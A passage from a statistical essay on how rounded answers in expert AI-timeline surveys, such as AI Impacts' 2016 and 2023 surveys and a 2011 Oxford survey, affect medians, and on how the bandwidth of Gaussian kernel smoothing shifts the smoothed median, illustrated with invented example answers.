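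Trumbo and Suess describe two anthropologists who measured the heights of the same 20 young men to the nearest millimetre. One got results about 1.75 millimetres higher on average. If they were measuring alike, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Rounding the same heights to centimetres raised that figure to 10%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The rounding unit was nearly six times as large as the difference. Anyone looking for a two-year change in a timeline survey has much the same problem when people answer in decades.

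Rounding also produces ties between questions. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. For 13 of these, the medians for 10%, 50% and 90% were either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. They include assembling any LEGO set, transcribing speech as well as a person, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Researchers may have thought these tasks were about equally far off, or they could have ranked them quite differently, and the medians don't show which.

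The same survey's answers about jobs appear to contradict each other. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median of 90 years until an even chance that machines could do every job, but a median of 100 years for an occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated. No single occupation can take longer to automate than all of them together. If people round waits of this length to the nearest 50 or 100 years, the ten-year gap between the medians may be meaningless, although some respondents may have been inconsistent.

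### How large the error can be

If respondents round to the nearest multiple of w years, no answer moves by more than w/2, and neither does the median. At least half of the respondents hold a belief at or before the true median, so at least half of the rounded answers are no later than w/2 after it. By the same reasoning, at least half are no earlier than w/2 before it. If people round to different units, the limit is half of the largest unit.

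The typical error of an individual answer is smaller. If the beliefs behind each round year are spread evenly over the interval it stands for, every error e between −w/2 and w/2 is equally likely, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} e^2\,de} \;=\; \frac{w}{\sqrt{12}} .$$

| Rounding unit | Beliefs that become 2050 | Largest error | Standard deviation of the error |
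|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2047.5 to 2052.5 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 2045 to 2055 | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| 50 years | 2025 to 2075 | 25 years | 14.4 years |

Rounding to the nearest decade adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.9 years, less than a third of the 10-year standard deviation that Sandberg and Bostrom chose for their kernels.

Rounding makes answers look slightly more spread out than the beliefs behind them. When beliefs vary smoothly over several rounding units, the errors have almost no correlation with the beliefs, so the two variances add:

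$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{answers}) \;\approx\; \operatorname{Var}(\text{beliefs}) + \frac{w^2}{12} .$$

Subtracting w²/12 from the variance of the answers estimates the variance of the beliefs. Statisticians call this Sheppard's correction, after William Sheppard, who published it in 1898. Trumbo and Suess drew 1,000 numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded them to integers. The variance rose by about 0.08, close to the formula's 1/12.

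The correction is tiny for timeline answers. Without the person who answered 3050, the invented answers have a standard deviation of 23.7 years, and subtracting 100/12 from the variance lowers it to 23.5. Including or excluding 3050 changes the standard deviation far more. The formula also assumes a single rounding unit and a distribution that tails off gradually at both ends. But people seem to use larger units for later dates, and timeline beliefs can't start before the present.

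Sheppard's correction doesn't change the mean, because upward and downward rounding errors largely cancel. If 21 people round to the nearest decade, the rounding error in their mean has a standard deviation of about 2.9/√21, or 0.6 years. With 875 people it is 0.1 years. Rounding can also add a bias that doesn't shrink with more respondents, but it is very small. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only five years, decade rounding shifts the average answer by about eight days at most.

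The median doesn't benefit in this way. If everyone rounds to decades and the true median is 2046, the people near the middle all write 2050, so their errors are in the same direction. A larger sample only makes it more certain that the reported median will be 2050, four years too late. Subtracting a fixed number of years wouldn't reliably correct this, because the error depends on where the true median falls within its decade, and rounding removes that information.

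This favors the mean only where extreme answers are rare. The mean of the 21 invented answers is 2103, but without the one answer of 3050 it is 2055.5. A trimmed mean is a compromise that leaves out a fixed share of the earliest and latest answers and averages the rest. Removing the four earliest and four latest answers from the example gives a trimmed mean of 2052.3. When two people change their answers from 2050 to 2040, the trimmed mean falls by 1.5 years and the median by ten.

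### Rounding in one direction

Rounding errors cancel in the mean only if people round up about as often as down. If everyone rounds up to the next decade, people who expect HLMI in 2041 and in 2049 both write 2050. Answers are then up to ten years too late, and five years too late on average. The mean and the median are both too late, however many people take part. A reported median of 2050 would mean the true median is between 2040 and 2050, whereas with rounding to the nearest decade it would be between 2045 and 2055.

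Trumbo and Suess point out that always rounding down, as computer programs do when they cut off a number's last digits, is equivalent to lowering every number by half a unit and then rounding to the nearest unit. Sheppard's correction can't detect this shift, because the errors are spread just as widely around their new centre and the variance looks the same.

The wording of a question could push people to round in one direction. A person who expects even odds in 2043 can truthfully answer 2050 when asked "by what year", because the chance will have reached 50% by then, but 2040 would be false. The Oxford form may therefore have encouraged some rounding up. AI Impacts (2022) asked researchers "How many years until you expect", which gives less reason to prefer the later number. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings, so this is a guess about how people read them.

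Uneven spacing between popular answers can also cause a shift, as with the waits of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years described earlier. Even symmetrical rounding can bias a single heap. Judging by most surveys, fewer people expect HLMI in the early 22nd century than in the late 21st. If people who round to the nearest 50 years write 2100 for anything from 2075 to 2125, most of them were thinking of a date before 2100. Early in the distribution, where the number of people is still rising from year to year, most people who round to a given year were thinking of a later one. Over a smooth distribution these two biases roughly cancel in the mean, but a single quartile or percentile is affected only by the bias of the heap it falls in.

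Ties cause a smaller bias. If people think in whole years and round every year ending in 5 up to the next decade, their answers are half a year too late on average. The statistics language R avoids this by rounding ties to the nearest even digit, so 2045 becomes 2040 and 2055 becomes 2060. Survey respondents presumably don't follow this rule, but half a year hardly matters here.

### The raw answers of AI researchers

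AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides evidence on a much larger scale than the Oxford form. Half of the respondents to each timing question got it in fixed-probabilities form and the other half in fixed-years form. Some answered about HLMI, which the survey defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered about full automation of labour, meaning machines could do the same for every occupation.

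The survey's headline year comes from curves fitted to the answers, but Adamczewski also tabulated the answers themselves. These are the waits in years given by the people who had to name a number of years:

| Event and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
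| Full automation, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| Full automation, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| Full automation, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

Of the 18 percentiles (counting the medians), 16 are multiples of 5 and 13 are multiples of 10. If the last digits were random, about four would be multiples of 5 and about two would be multiples of 10. The two that aren't multiples of 5, 2 and 7 years, are among the shortest waits.

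Adamczewski doesn't give the share of individual answers that are round, but the percentiles allow a rough estimate. A percentile is normally one person's answer, so the chance that it is round is about the same as the share of people who gave round answers. This suggests that around nine in ten answers were multiples of 5. With only eighteen percentiles, though, the true share could also be two thirds or three quarters. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can count the round ones.

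Respondents in 2016 seem to have rounded more coarsely when their estimates were further away. Among the median 50% estimates for the 32 narrow tasks, all 19 of ten years or more are multiples of 5, compared with 4 of the 13 shorter ones. A single rounding unit for the whole survey would therefore be too coarse for the near dates or too fine for the distant ones.

The enormous means result from answers of "never", which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues entered as 100,000,000 years in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article on the survey. Four such answers among the 875 people who gave waits for HLMI would by themselves produce a mean of about 457,000 years, which matches the figure for the 90% question. A mean like that is unusable even if the rounding errors cancel out.

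Some of the unround answers in the data may have started as round calendar years. A few people typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues subtracted the year of the survey. Someone who wrote 2050 in 2023 therefore appears as 27, which looks like a carefully chosen figure. A count of multiples of 5 would miss these answers unless it also included round calendar years.

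When a survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities, respondents round the probabilities instead. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. Of the corresponding 15th and 85th percentiles, only one, 4%, is not a multiple of 5.

A large sample can also make a heaped median look more certain than it is. With 875 answers, the usual 95% interval for the median runs from about the 409th-lowest answer to the 467th. If all 59 people in that range, only 7% of respondents, wrote "20 years", both ends of the interval are 20. The interval would account for chance in who took part, but not for the possibility that the people in the middle were thinking of 17 or 23.

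The raw medians still show that researchers' expectations changed a great deal between 2016 and 2023. In AI Impacts' results for 2016, the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 15, 40 and 100 years. By 2023 they had fallen to 5, 20 and 50. The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2056 (AI Impacts also gives 2057) to 2043. If people rounded to the nearest ten years, 40 could stand for anything from 35 to 45 and 20 for anything from 15 to 25, so the calendar date could have moved by anywhere from 3 to 23 years. Rounding to the nearest decade can't account for the whole change, but it leaves the size of the change very uncertain.

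Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing trimmed means of the 50% answers from 2022 and 2023. They found that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4. Unlike the interval around a heaped median, this one reflects the spread of answers across several heaps. It would still not account for a consistent tendency to round up or down, although that tendency would cancel in the subtraction if it added the same number of years in both surveys.

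## How Gaussian kernel smoothing works on dated answers

Kernel smoothing still summarizes the answers with a median, but the median comes from a smooth cumulative curve instead of a stepped one. The method needs only the answers and a bandwidth σ.

### From the answers to the smoothed median

Suppose n people answer with the years x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The procedure has four steps.

1. Centre a normal curve with standard deviation σ on each answer.
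2. Pick a year t and work out how much of each curve lies at or before it. For the answer xᵢ this is Φ((t − xᵢ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ is 0.5 at zero, 0.84 at one and 0.98 at two.
3. Average these shares over all the answers:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-x_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

4. Repeat for other years until F(t) equals one half. That year is the smoothed median.

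The statistician Nadaraya introduced this estimator in 1964, according to *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (Zambom and Dias, 2012). Adding up the bell curves first and then accumulating the total from left to right gives the same result.

Here is the calculation for t = 2050 with the 21 invented answers and σ = 10, the bandwidth of the 2011 figure.

| Answer | People | (2050 − answer)/σ | Share of each curve by 2050 | People counted by 2050 |
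|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.93 |
| 2040 | 6 | 1 | 84.1% | 5.05 |
| 2050 | 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 2.00 |
| 2060 | 2 | −1 | 15.9% | 0.32 |
| 2080 | 2 | −3 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 2100 | 3 | −5 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| 3050 | 1 | −100 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 21 | | | 10.30 |

F(2050) is 10.30/21, or 49.0%. The same sum for 2051 gives 50.8%, so the smoothed median is about 2050.5, half a year later than the raw median.

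Counting half of the four people who wrote 2050 gives a share of 52%. The smoothed share is lower because the heap at 2040 is larger than the one at 2060. The six curves centred on 2040 have almost one person's worth of area after 2050, while the two centred on 2060 have a third of a person's worth before it. Smoothing therefore makes the median depend on the sizes of nearby heaps as well as the order of the answers.

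The smoothed distribution is also what a simple simulation would produce. Pick one of the 21 answers at random, add a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and repeat many times. Coblenz, Grothe and colleagues (2021), in *Smooth bootstrapping of copula functionals*, use this equivalence to work out what smoothing does to a distribution in general. Since the added number averages zero, the mean stays the same. Since it is independent of the answer, the variances add:

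$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{smoothed}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{answers}) + \sigma^2$$

If we exclude the person who wrote 3050, smoothing at σ = 10 raises the standard deviation of the invented answers from 23.7 to 25.7 years. Smoothing can move the median in either direction.

### What the method assumes

Smoothing gives the right distribution of beliefs if each belief equals the reported year plus an error whose distribution is the same for every reported year. Some people who write 2050 would then have 2044 in mind and others 2057, and the beliefs of people who write 2100 would be scattered around 2100 in the same way.

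Statisticians call this a Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. *Kernel Density Estimation with Berkson Error* (Long, El Karoui and Rice, 2014) gives the example of children's exposure to nitrogen dioxide. Researchers know the concentrations in the kitchen and bedroom, and each child's exposure varies around a value calculated from them. *Density Deconvolution with Small Berkson Errors* (Rimal and Pensky, 2018) points out that incomes can have a similar error when people only tick a salary range and the analyst records its midpoint, because the true income lies somewhere around that midpoint. In both cases, smoothing restores some of the real variation that the recorded values leave out.

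A bathroom scale that sometimes reads a kilogram too high and sometimes a kilogram too low has the opposite problem. Its readings vary more than people's true weights because they also include the scale's errors. This is classical measurement error, in which the report equals the truth plus an independent error. Recovering the distribution of weights requires removing the noise, a calculation called deconvolution, and the result is narrower than the distribution of readings. Smoothing the readings would make their distribution even wider.

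Rounding looks like a Berkson error, since people who write 2050 have a range of years in mind. But more of their beliefs probably lie on the side of 2050 where the distribution is higher, as with answers of 2100, while a bell curve centred on the reported year gives both sides equal weight.

When answers are rounded to the nearest multiple of w years, Sheppard's correction subtracts w²/12 from their variance. Smoothing with a kernel that has the same variance as the rounding error adds w²/12 instead, so it overstates the variance of the beliefs by w²/6. This error is negligible for decade rounding. The standard deviation of the 20 ordinary answers is 23.5 years with Sheppard's correction and 23.9 years with smoothing at σ = 2.9. Smoothing at σ = 10 gives a standard deviation more than two years above the corrected one.

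Using a single σ also assumes that the error is the same size for every answer, which is doubtful if people round later dates more coarsely. The same σ can't describe both a respondent who chose between 2035 and 2040 and one who chose between 2100 and 2150.

### A ten-year kernel for ten-year rounding

If smoothing is meant to account for rounding, the rounding error should determine the bandwidth. Long and colleagues start from Delaigle's estimator for Berkson errors, which replaces each observation with the distribution of the error and so has no parameters to tune.

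Decade rounding corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9 years, or a variance of 8.3. The 2011 kernel has a variance of 100, twelve times as large.

| σ | Variance compared with decade rounding | Share of the curve within 5 years of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 1 times | 92% |
| 5 years | 3 times | 68% |
| 10 years | 12 times | 38% |

With a standard deviation (σ) of 10 years, 62% of the curve for an answer of 2050 lies before 2045 or after 2055. People who had those years in mind and rounded to the nearest decade would have answered 2040, 2060 or a more distant decade. A standard deviation of 10 years would match rounding to the nearest 35 years or so (10 × √12).

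Sandberg and Bostrom may simply have set σ equal to the rounding unit, an easy choice because both are widths in years. But the rounding unit is the full width of the interval of years rounded to the same answer, while σ is the standard deviation of a normal curve, which is much wider than σ. With σ = 10, the curve is about 24 years wide at half its maximum height. Making it 10 years wide there would require a σ of about 4.2.

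The small sample is a separate reason to smooth by more than the rounding error. With only thirty-odd answers, another group of similar people would have produced different heaps. Long and colleagues found that when the error is small, smoothing with the error distribution alone can leave large spikes at the observed values, and some extra smoothing gives a better estimate. Rimal and Pensky proved that in some cases the extra smoothing is unnecessary once the error passes a threshold, which depends on the sample size and on how smooth the distributions are.

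Independent variances add, so smoothing with a kernel of σ = 10 years is equivalent to smoothing by 2.9 years to account for rounding and then by another 9.6 years for some other reason. Sample size might justify part of the 9.6 years, but rounding to decades is the only reason mentioned in the caption to the 2011 figure.

### How much smoothing hides the heaps

A kernel that matches the rounding error leaves visible bumps at the round years. Their size has an exact formula if the heaps are equal and w years apart. The smoothed density, meaning the height of the summed bell curves, then repeats every w years, so it can be written as a constant plus cosine waves. *CASSI-GS* (2026), a paper on reconstructing images from a spectral camera, derives the strength of each wave with the Poisson summation formula. With a heap at t = 0, the density relative to its average is

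$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-2\pi^2k^2\sigma^2/w^2}\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{w} .$$

*The Gaussian Wave Packet Transform via Quadrature Rules* (2020) has the same identity in different notation.

The waves after the first are usually tiny, because k is squared in the exponent. The density then rises above and falls below its average by about

$$2\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/w^2} .$$

For heaps ten years apart, this ripple is 39% of the average density at σ = 2.9 years, 1.4% at σ = 5 and about five parts in a billion at σ = 10. Keeping it below 1% requires a σ of about 0.52 times the spacing between heaps, or 5.2 years for decade heaps. The 2011 bandwidth is nearly twice that.

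A ripple is more noticeable in a graph of the density than in the median, so someone who only wants the median can tolerate a bumpy curve. The distribution function accumulates the density, so each bump largely cancels against the dip beside it. With equal heaps ten years apart and σ = 2.9, the 39% ripple moves the median by at most 0.6 years.

The wide kernel is useful, however, where answers are more than ten years apart. In the example, nobody answers between 2060 and 2080 or between 2080 and 2100. Later dates in real surveys are often 50 years apart. The next table gives the density midway between two equal heaps as a percentage of the average density. A figure near 100% means the kernel has filled the gap.

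| σ | Heaps 10 years apart | Heaps 20 years apart | Heaps 50 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 62% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 99% | 43% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 99% | 18% |
| 25 years | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With σ = 2.9, the example's curve would imply that almost nobody has a 50% year around 2070, which is hard to believe. Setting σ = 10 closes that gap. If Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a smooth curve through the sparse later answers, 10 years was a reasonable choice, although it doesn't match rounding to decades. Even 10 years would be too narrow to fill the gaps between answers at 2100, 2150 and 2200.

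A bandwidth wide enough to fill the gaps between distant years also blurs the part of the distribution where answers are crowded. Zambom and Dias call this the main drawback of kernel estimates for long-tailed distributions. A small bandwidth leaves spurious bumps in the tail, and one large enough to remove them can also remove real features elsewhere. Groß and Rendtel (2015), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Heaped Data*, describe a similar problem in a German household survey, where women's reported weights and people's spending on eating out spike at round values. Widening the kernel until the spikes disappear makes the tails of the distribution too heavy.

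Their own method begins with a very wide kernel, such as one with a bandwidth of twice the largest rounding unit, but they use the resulting curve only as a first guess and replace it as the calculation proceeds. By this standard, the 2011 curve resembles a first guess more than an estimate.

One option is to give each answer its own bandwidth, σᵢ, an idea that Zambom and Dias trace to Breiman, Meisel and Purcell in 1977. σᵢ then replaces σ in the formula for F(t). For example, σᵢ could be 2.9 years for an answer of 2040, to reflect rounding to decades, and 14.4 years for an answer of 2150, to reflect rounding to half-centuries. The analyst still has to guess which unit each person used, because someone who wrote 2100 may have rounded to the nearest 10, 50 or 100 years.

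### "Never" and extreme dates

A respondent who says "never" has no year on which to centre a curve. The simplest solution is to leave that person out of the sum but still count them in n. In the 2011 survey, the two sceptics have no 50% year, so the smoothed curve of 50% years would level off at 33/35, or 94%. Three more people have no 90% year, so that curve would level off at 30/35, or 86%. If more than half of the respondents said "never", the curve would not reach 50% and there would be no smoothed median.

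The alternative is to leave people who answer "never" out of n as well. The curve then rises to 100%, but it describes only people who think HLMI will at some point become more likely than not. If we add one person who says "never" to the 21 invented answers, the smoothed median at σ = 10 is 2052.0 with that person counted in n and 2050.5 without. The raw median is 2050 either way, because the middle answers are all 2050. Analysts who report a smoothed median should therefore state how they treated "never", even when the choice doesn't change the raw median.

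Counting "never" answers is usually better than excluding them. Someone who thinks the chance of HLMI will eventually reach 52% may give a very late year for a 50% chance, while someone who thinks it will stop at 48% has to say "never". Their opinions are nearly the same, so it would be odd to count only the first.

Very late dates have no more influence on the smoothed median than on the raw one. At σ = 10, the curve for 3050 contributes nothing to F(t) in this century, so replacing 3050 with 10,000 or "never" leaves the smoothed median at 2050.5.

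Deleting the late answer does lower the smoothed median, to 2049.2, because with 20 people instead of 21, F(t) has to reach only 10 people instead of 10.5. Sandberg and Bostrom left two extreme outliers out of their boxplot, which made the other answers easier to see. Leaving them out of the smoothing as well would have shifted the distribution earlier.

The late answer makes the smoothed curve look strange. F(t) levels off at 95% early in the 22nd century, stays there for about 900 years and then rises to 100% within a few decades. A σ of 10 years implies that a person who wrote 3050 had a 95% chance of meaning a date between 3030 and 3070. More likely, they meant something like "in a thousand years or so".

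### Curves that begin before the survey

Because a normal curve has no earliest year, some of the smoothed distribution lies before the survey, although nobody who gives a future date for HLMI thinks it has already arrived. In the example, the share before 2011 is about 0.5% at σ = 10, 5% at σ = 20, and 11% at σ = 30.

This hardly affects the 2011 figure, because the earliest 50% year was 2030. It has a larger effect on the 10% years, which began in 2015. At σ = 10, 34% of the area under the curve for an answer of 2015 lies before the survey. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median wait for a 10% chance of HLMI was five years, and 31% of the area under the curve for that answer would lie in the past.

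Statisticians have the same difficulty with incomes, survival times and other quantities that can't be negative. *Estimating a Signal In the Presence of an Unknown Background* (2011) explains that uncorrected estimates are too low just inside the boundary, because some of the kernel's area spills over it and there are no data on the other side to make up for the loss. Some corrections that change the kernel's shape near the boundary often produce negative densities. In a timeline survey, a negative density would mean that the share of people whose 50% year has passed falls over time.

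Three other remedies avoid negative values.

**Reflection** folds the misplaced area forward. The analyst adds a mirror image of every answer on the other side of the survey date, as *Bandwidth Selection for Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2007) describes for data that start at zero. An answer of 2030 gets a partner at 1992, which is 19 years before 2011 instead of 19 years after it. The part of the partner's curve that lies after 2011 then replaces the area that the original curve lost. If s is the survey date, the corrected function is

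$$F_{\text{reflected}}(t) = F(t) - F(2s-t), \qquad t \ge s .$$

**Truncation** cuts each curve off at the survey date and enlarges the rest until its area is again 1, so that every respondent still counts as one person. *A transformation-based approach to Gaussian mixture density estimation for bounded data* (2018) credits the method of cutting and rescaling the kernel to Gasser and Müller in 1979, and reflection to Schuster in 1985. For timeline answers, the truncated function is

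$$F_{\text{truncated}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-x_i}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-x_i}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-x_i}{\sigma}\right)} .$$

**Smoothing the logarithm of the horizon** avoids creating the misplaced area. The analyst subtracts the survey date from each answer, takes the logarithm of the result, applies the normal kernel to the logarithms and converts back to years:

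$$F_{\log}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t-s)-\ln(x_i-s)}{\tau}\right) .$$

Here τ is the bandwidth on the logarithmic scale. As t approaches the survey date, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so no curve can cross that date. Jones, Nguyen and McLachlan (2018) provide software for this approach in *Positive data kernel density estimation via the logKDE package for R*.

The table compares the share of the 21 invented respondents counted by 2050 under each method. In the last row, τ is σ/39, which makes the curve for an answer of 2050 about as wide as in the other rows.

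| Method | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.0% | 45.0% | 43.9% |
| Reflection | 49.0% | 44.9% | 43.1% |
| Truncation | 49.0% | 43.5% | 39.1% |
| Logarithm of the horizon | 50.7% | 48.3% | 47.7% |

Reflection barely changes the share by 2050, because the area before 2011 already counted toward it and mostly lands between 2011 and 2050 when folded forward. The early part of the curve can still be implausible. At σ = 30, reflection implies that 10% of respondents have a 50% year before 2020, although nobody answered earlier than 2030.

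Truncation moves the answers later, because rescaling the rest of a curve puts more of its area after 2050. At σ = 30, the curve for an answer of 2030 has a mean of 2043 after truncation. Rescaling the combined curve instead of each person's curve would lower the share by 2050 further, to 37.0%, because people with early answers lose the most area and would then count for less than others.

Besides changing the boundary, smoothing the logarithm makes the width of each curve proportional to the horizon. With τ = 10/39, the curves have a standard deviation of roughly 5 years for an answer of 2030, 10 years for 2050 and 23 years for 2100. For an answer of 3050, the middle two thirds of the curve runs from about 2815 to 3354, which is a more believable reading of such a date than 3040 to 3060. The share by 2050 is higher than with the other methods because the curves centred on 2030 and 2040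 are narrower and have less of their area after 2050.

Each converted curve keeps its median at the reported year but has a longer tail on the late side, which raises the mean. In the example, the mean rises by about three years at τ = 10/39, mostly because of the person who wrote 3050.

Sources differ on how well the logarithm works. Graf and Tillé, in *Estimating the income density function*, recommend it for incomes because it reduces the influence of very large values on the estimate, and their variance estimates were much less biased in simulations. *Local-likelihood transformation kernel density estimation for positive random variables* (2016) finds the plain version inadequate for estimating the density. Converting a density back from logarithms means dividing it by the horizon, which magnifies errors when the horizon is short. These errors matter for a graph of the years just after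 the survey, but much less for a median several decades away.

The logarithm suits timeline answers if the rounding unit grows in proportion to the horizon. It fits less well if people round to calendar decades regardless of distance, since answers of 2030 and 2060 would then have the same rounding error but get curves of different widths. Also, a wait of zero years has no logarithm. Graf and Tillé add a constant to every income before taking logarithms when some incomes are zero or negative, and the same adjustment would work for waits.

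## How the choice of bandwidth moves the median

Smoothing with σ = 10 moves the median of the 21 invented answers from 2050 to 2050.5. Other bandwidths move it further, and some move it earlier.

| σ (years) | Smoothed median | Shift from the raw median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 2050 | 0 |
| 2 | 2049.4 | −0.6 |
| 2.9 | 2049.1 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 2049.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 2050.5 | +0.5 |
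| 20 | 2054.0 | +4.0 |
| 30 | 2056.1 | +6.1 |
| 100 | 2061.8 | +11.8 |

Matching the kernel to decade rounding (σ = 2.9 years) instead of using the 2011 survey's bandwidth of 10 years would move the median by about a year and a half.

### Why the median moves earlier and then later

With a very narrow kernel, the curves around 2040 and 2060 don't reach 2050, so the median falls within the curves of the four people who answered 2050. Nine people gave earlier answers and eight gave later ones. Half of the 21 answers is 10.5, so the area before the median must include the nine earlier answers plus 1.5 of the four, or 37.5% of the area of their curves. A normal curve reaches 37.5% of its area 0.32 standard deviations before its centre, so the median is 2050 − 0.32σ, where σ is the kernel's standard deviation. If eight answers had been earlier and nine later, the median would have been 2050 +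 0.32σ.

The median is earliest, at 2048.9, when σ is about 4. With wider kernels, more of the weight from the large heap at 2040 falls after 2050, so the cumulative count reaches 10.5, half the total, later. The smoothed median is back at 2050 when σ = 8.5, and the long tail of late answers pulls it past 2050 as σ increases further. No answer is more than 20 years before 2050, but three are 50 years after it, and a wide kernel makes the median more sensitive to these distances.

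The shift at σ = 10 is only half a year partly because 10 happens to be close to the bandwidth at which the two effects cancel. A second invented set of 21 answers has one of 2030, five of 2040, two of 2045, five of 2050, one each of 2060 and 2070, three of 2080, two of 2100 and one of 3050. It has the same earliest answer, quartiles, median and latest answer as the first set, but its smoothed median at σ = 10 is 2053.1. Both sets are compatible with the figures that Sandberg and Bostrom published, so those figures don't determine the smoothed median of the 2011 survey to within two or three years.

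### The shift for a smooth distribution

The direction and size of the shift are easier to predict when the answers have no heaps. Let F be the distribution function of the unrounded answers, f its density and m its median. Smoothing replaces F(t) with an average of F over the years around t. If F were a straight line there, the higher values on one side would cancel the lower values on the other, so only the curvature of F matters. Hjort and Walker (2000), in *A Note on Kernel Density Estimators With Optimal Bandwidths*, give the average value of the smoothed function, which for a Gaussian kernel is

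$$F_\sigma(t) \approx F(t) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'(t) .$$

Suppose the smoothed median is m + δ, where δ is small. The smoothed function equals one half there, and F(m) is also one half, so

$$\frac12 \approx \frac12 + f(m)\,\delta + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'(m), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{f'(m)}{f(m)} .$$

*Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) takes the same last step for a related problem. It divides the error in the distribution function by the density and reverses the sign to get the error in a quantile.

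The ratio f′(m)/f(m) is the proportional rate of change of the density at the median. If the density is falling by 2% a year there, a kernel with σ = 10 years moves the median one year later, and doubling σ quadruples the shift. If the median is at the peak of the distribution, as in a bell curve, smoothing doesn't move it. Timeline answers usually have a long late tail, so the median normally falls after the peak and smoothing moves it later.

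A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve, gives a simple result. Write h for the horizon, m for its median and s for the standard deviation of its logarithm. Then

$$\frac{f'(h)}{f(h)} = -\frac{1}{h}\left(1+\frac{\ln h-\ln m}{s^2}\right),$$

which is −1/m at the median. The shift is therefore

$$\delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2m},$$

and s has dropped out. For the 2011 survey, with a median horizon of 39 years and σ = 10, the shift is 100/78, or about 1.3 years. Halving the horizon doubles it.

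The approximation works only when σ is small compared with the spread of the answers. At σ = 30 it gives a shift of 11.5 years for a 39-year horizon, almost twice the shift in the first invented example. It also doesn't account for heaps, so it can't reproduce the earlier medians at σ = 2 and σ = 5.

### Very wide kernels and the mean

The smoothed median doesn't keep growing with the square of σ. When σ is much larger than the differences between the answers, each person's curve is nearly straight around the middle:

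$$\Phi(u) \approx \frac12 + \frac{u}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

Putting this into the condition F(t) = ½ leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t-x_i) = 0,$$

and the solution is the mean of the answers. A kernel smoother is therefore a compromise between the median, at σ = 0, and the mean, at infinite σ. Other smoothers have this property by design. The estimator in *Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* (2025) is an explicit hybrid of a quantile and a mean.

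In the first example the mean is 2103, because one person answered 3050. The smoothed median approaches the mean as σ grows, but slowly. It is 2062 at σ = 100 and 2097 at σ = 1,000. Nobody would choose a kernel that wide, but this limit explains why the medians in the table drift later. The other 20 answers have a mean of 2055.5, five and a half years after the median, and wide kernels pull the smoothed median towards 2055.5 and then past it.

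If some people answer "never" and the analyst keeps them in the total, the median no longer approaches a limit as the kernel widens. Suppose two of 35 people say "never". The median is then the year by which the smoothed curve reaches 17.5 of the 33 people who named a year, slightly more than half. With a very wide kernel, the median is the mean of those 33 answers plus 0.076σ, which keeps growing as σ increases. At σ = 10 this extra term would be less than a year.

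### What smoothing gains

If two of the 21 people change their answers from 2050 to 2040, the raw median falls by ten years. The smoothed median falls by less, and a wider kernel makes the drop smaller.

| σ (years) | Median before | Median after | Fall (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 2 | 2049.4 | 2043.1 | 6.3 |
| 2.9 | 2049.1 | 2044.3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2049.0 | 2046.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2050.5 | 2048.6 | 1.9 |
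| 20 | 2054.0 | 2052.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2056.1 | 2054.9 | 1.2 |

At σ = 10 the two people also have about equal effects. The first change lowers the median from 2050.5 to 2049.6, and the second lowers it to 2048.6. Most of the improvement comes by σ = 10, since raising σ from 10 to 30 reduces the fall by only another 0.7 years. It also makes the median 5.5 years later.

Whether a shift of a year or two matters depends on how precise the median was to begin with. For a random sample of n people, the standard error of the raw median is roughly

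$$\frac{1}{2f(m)\sqrt{n}} .$$

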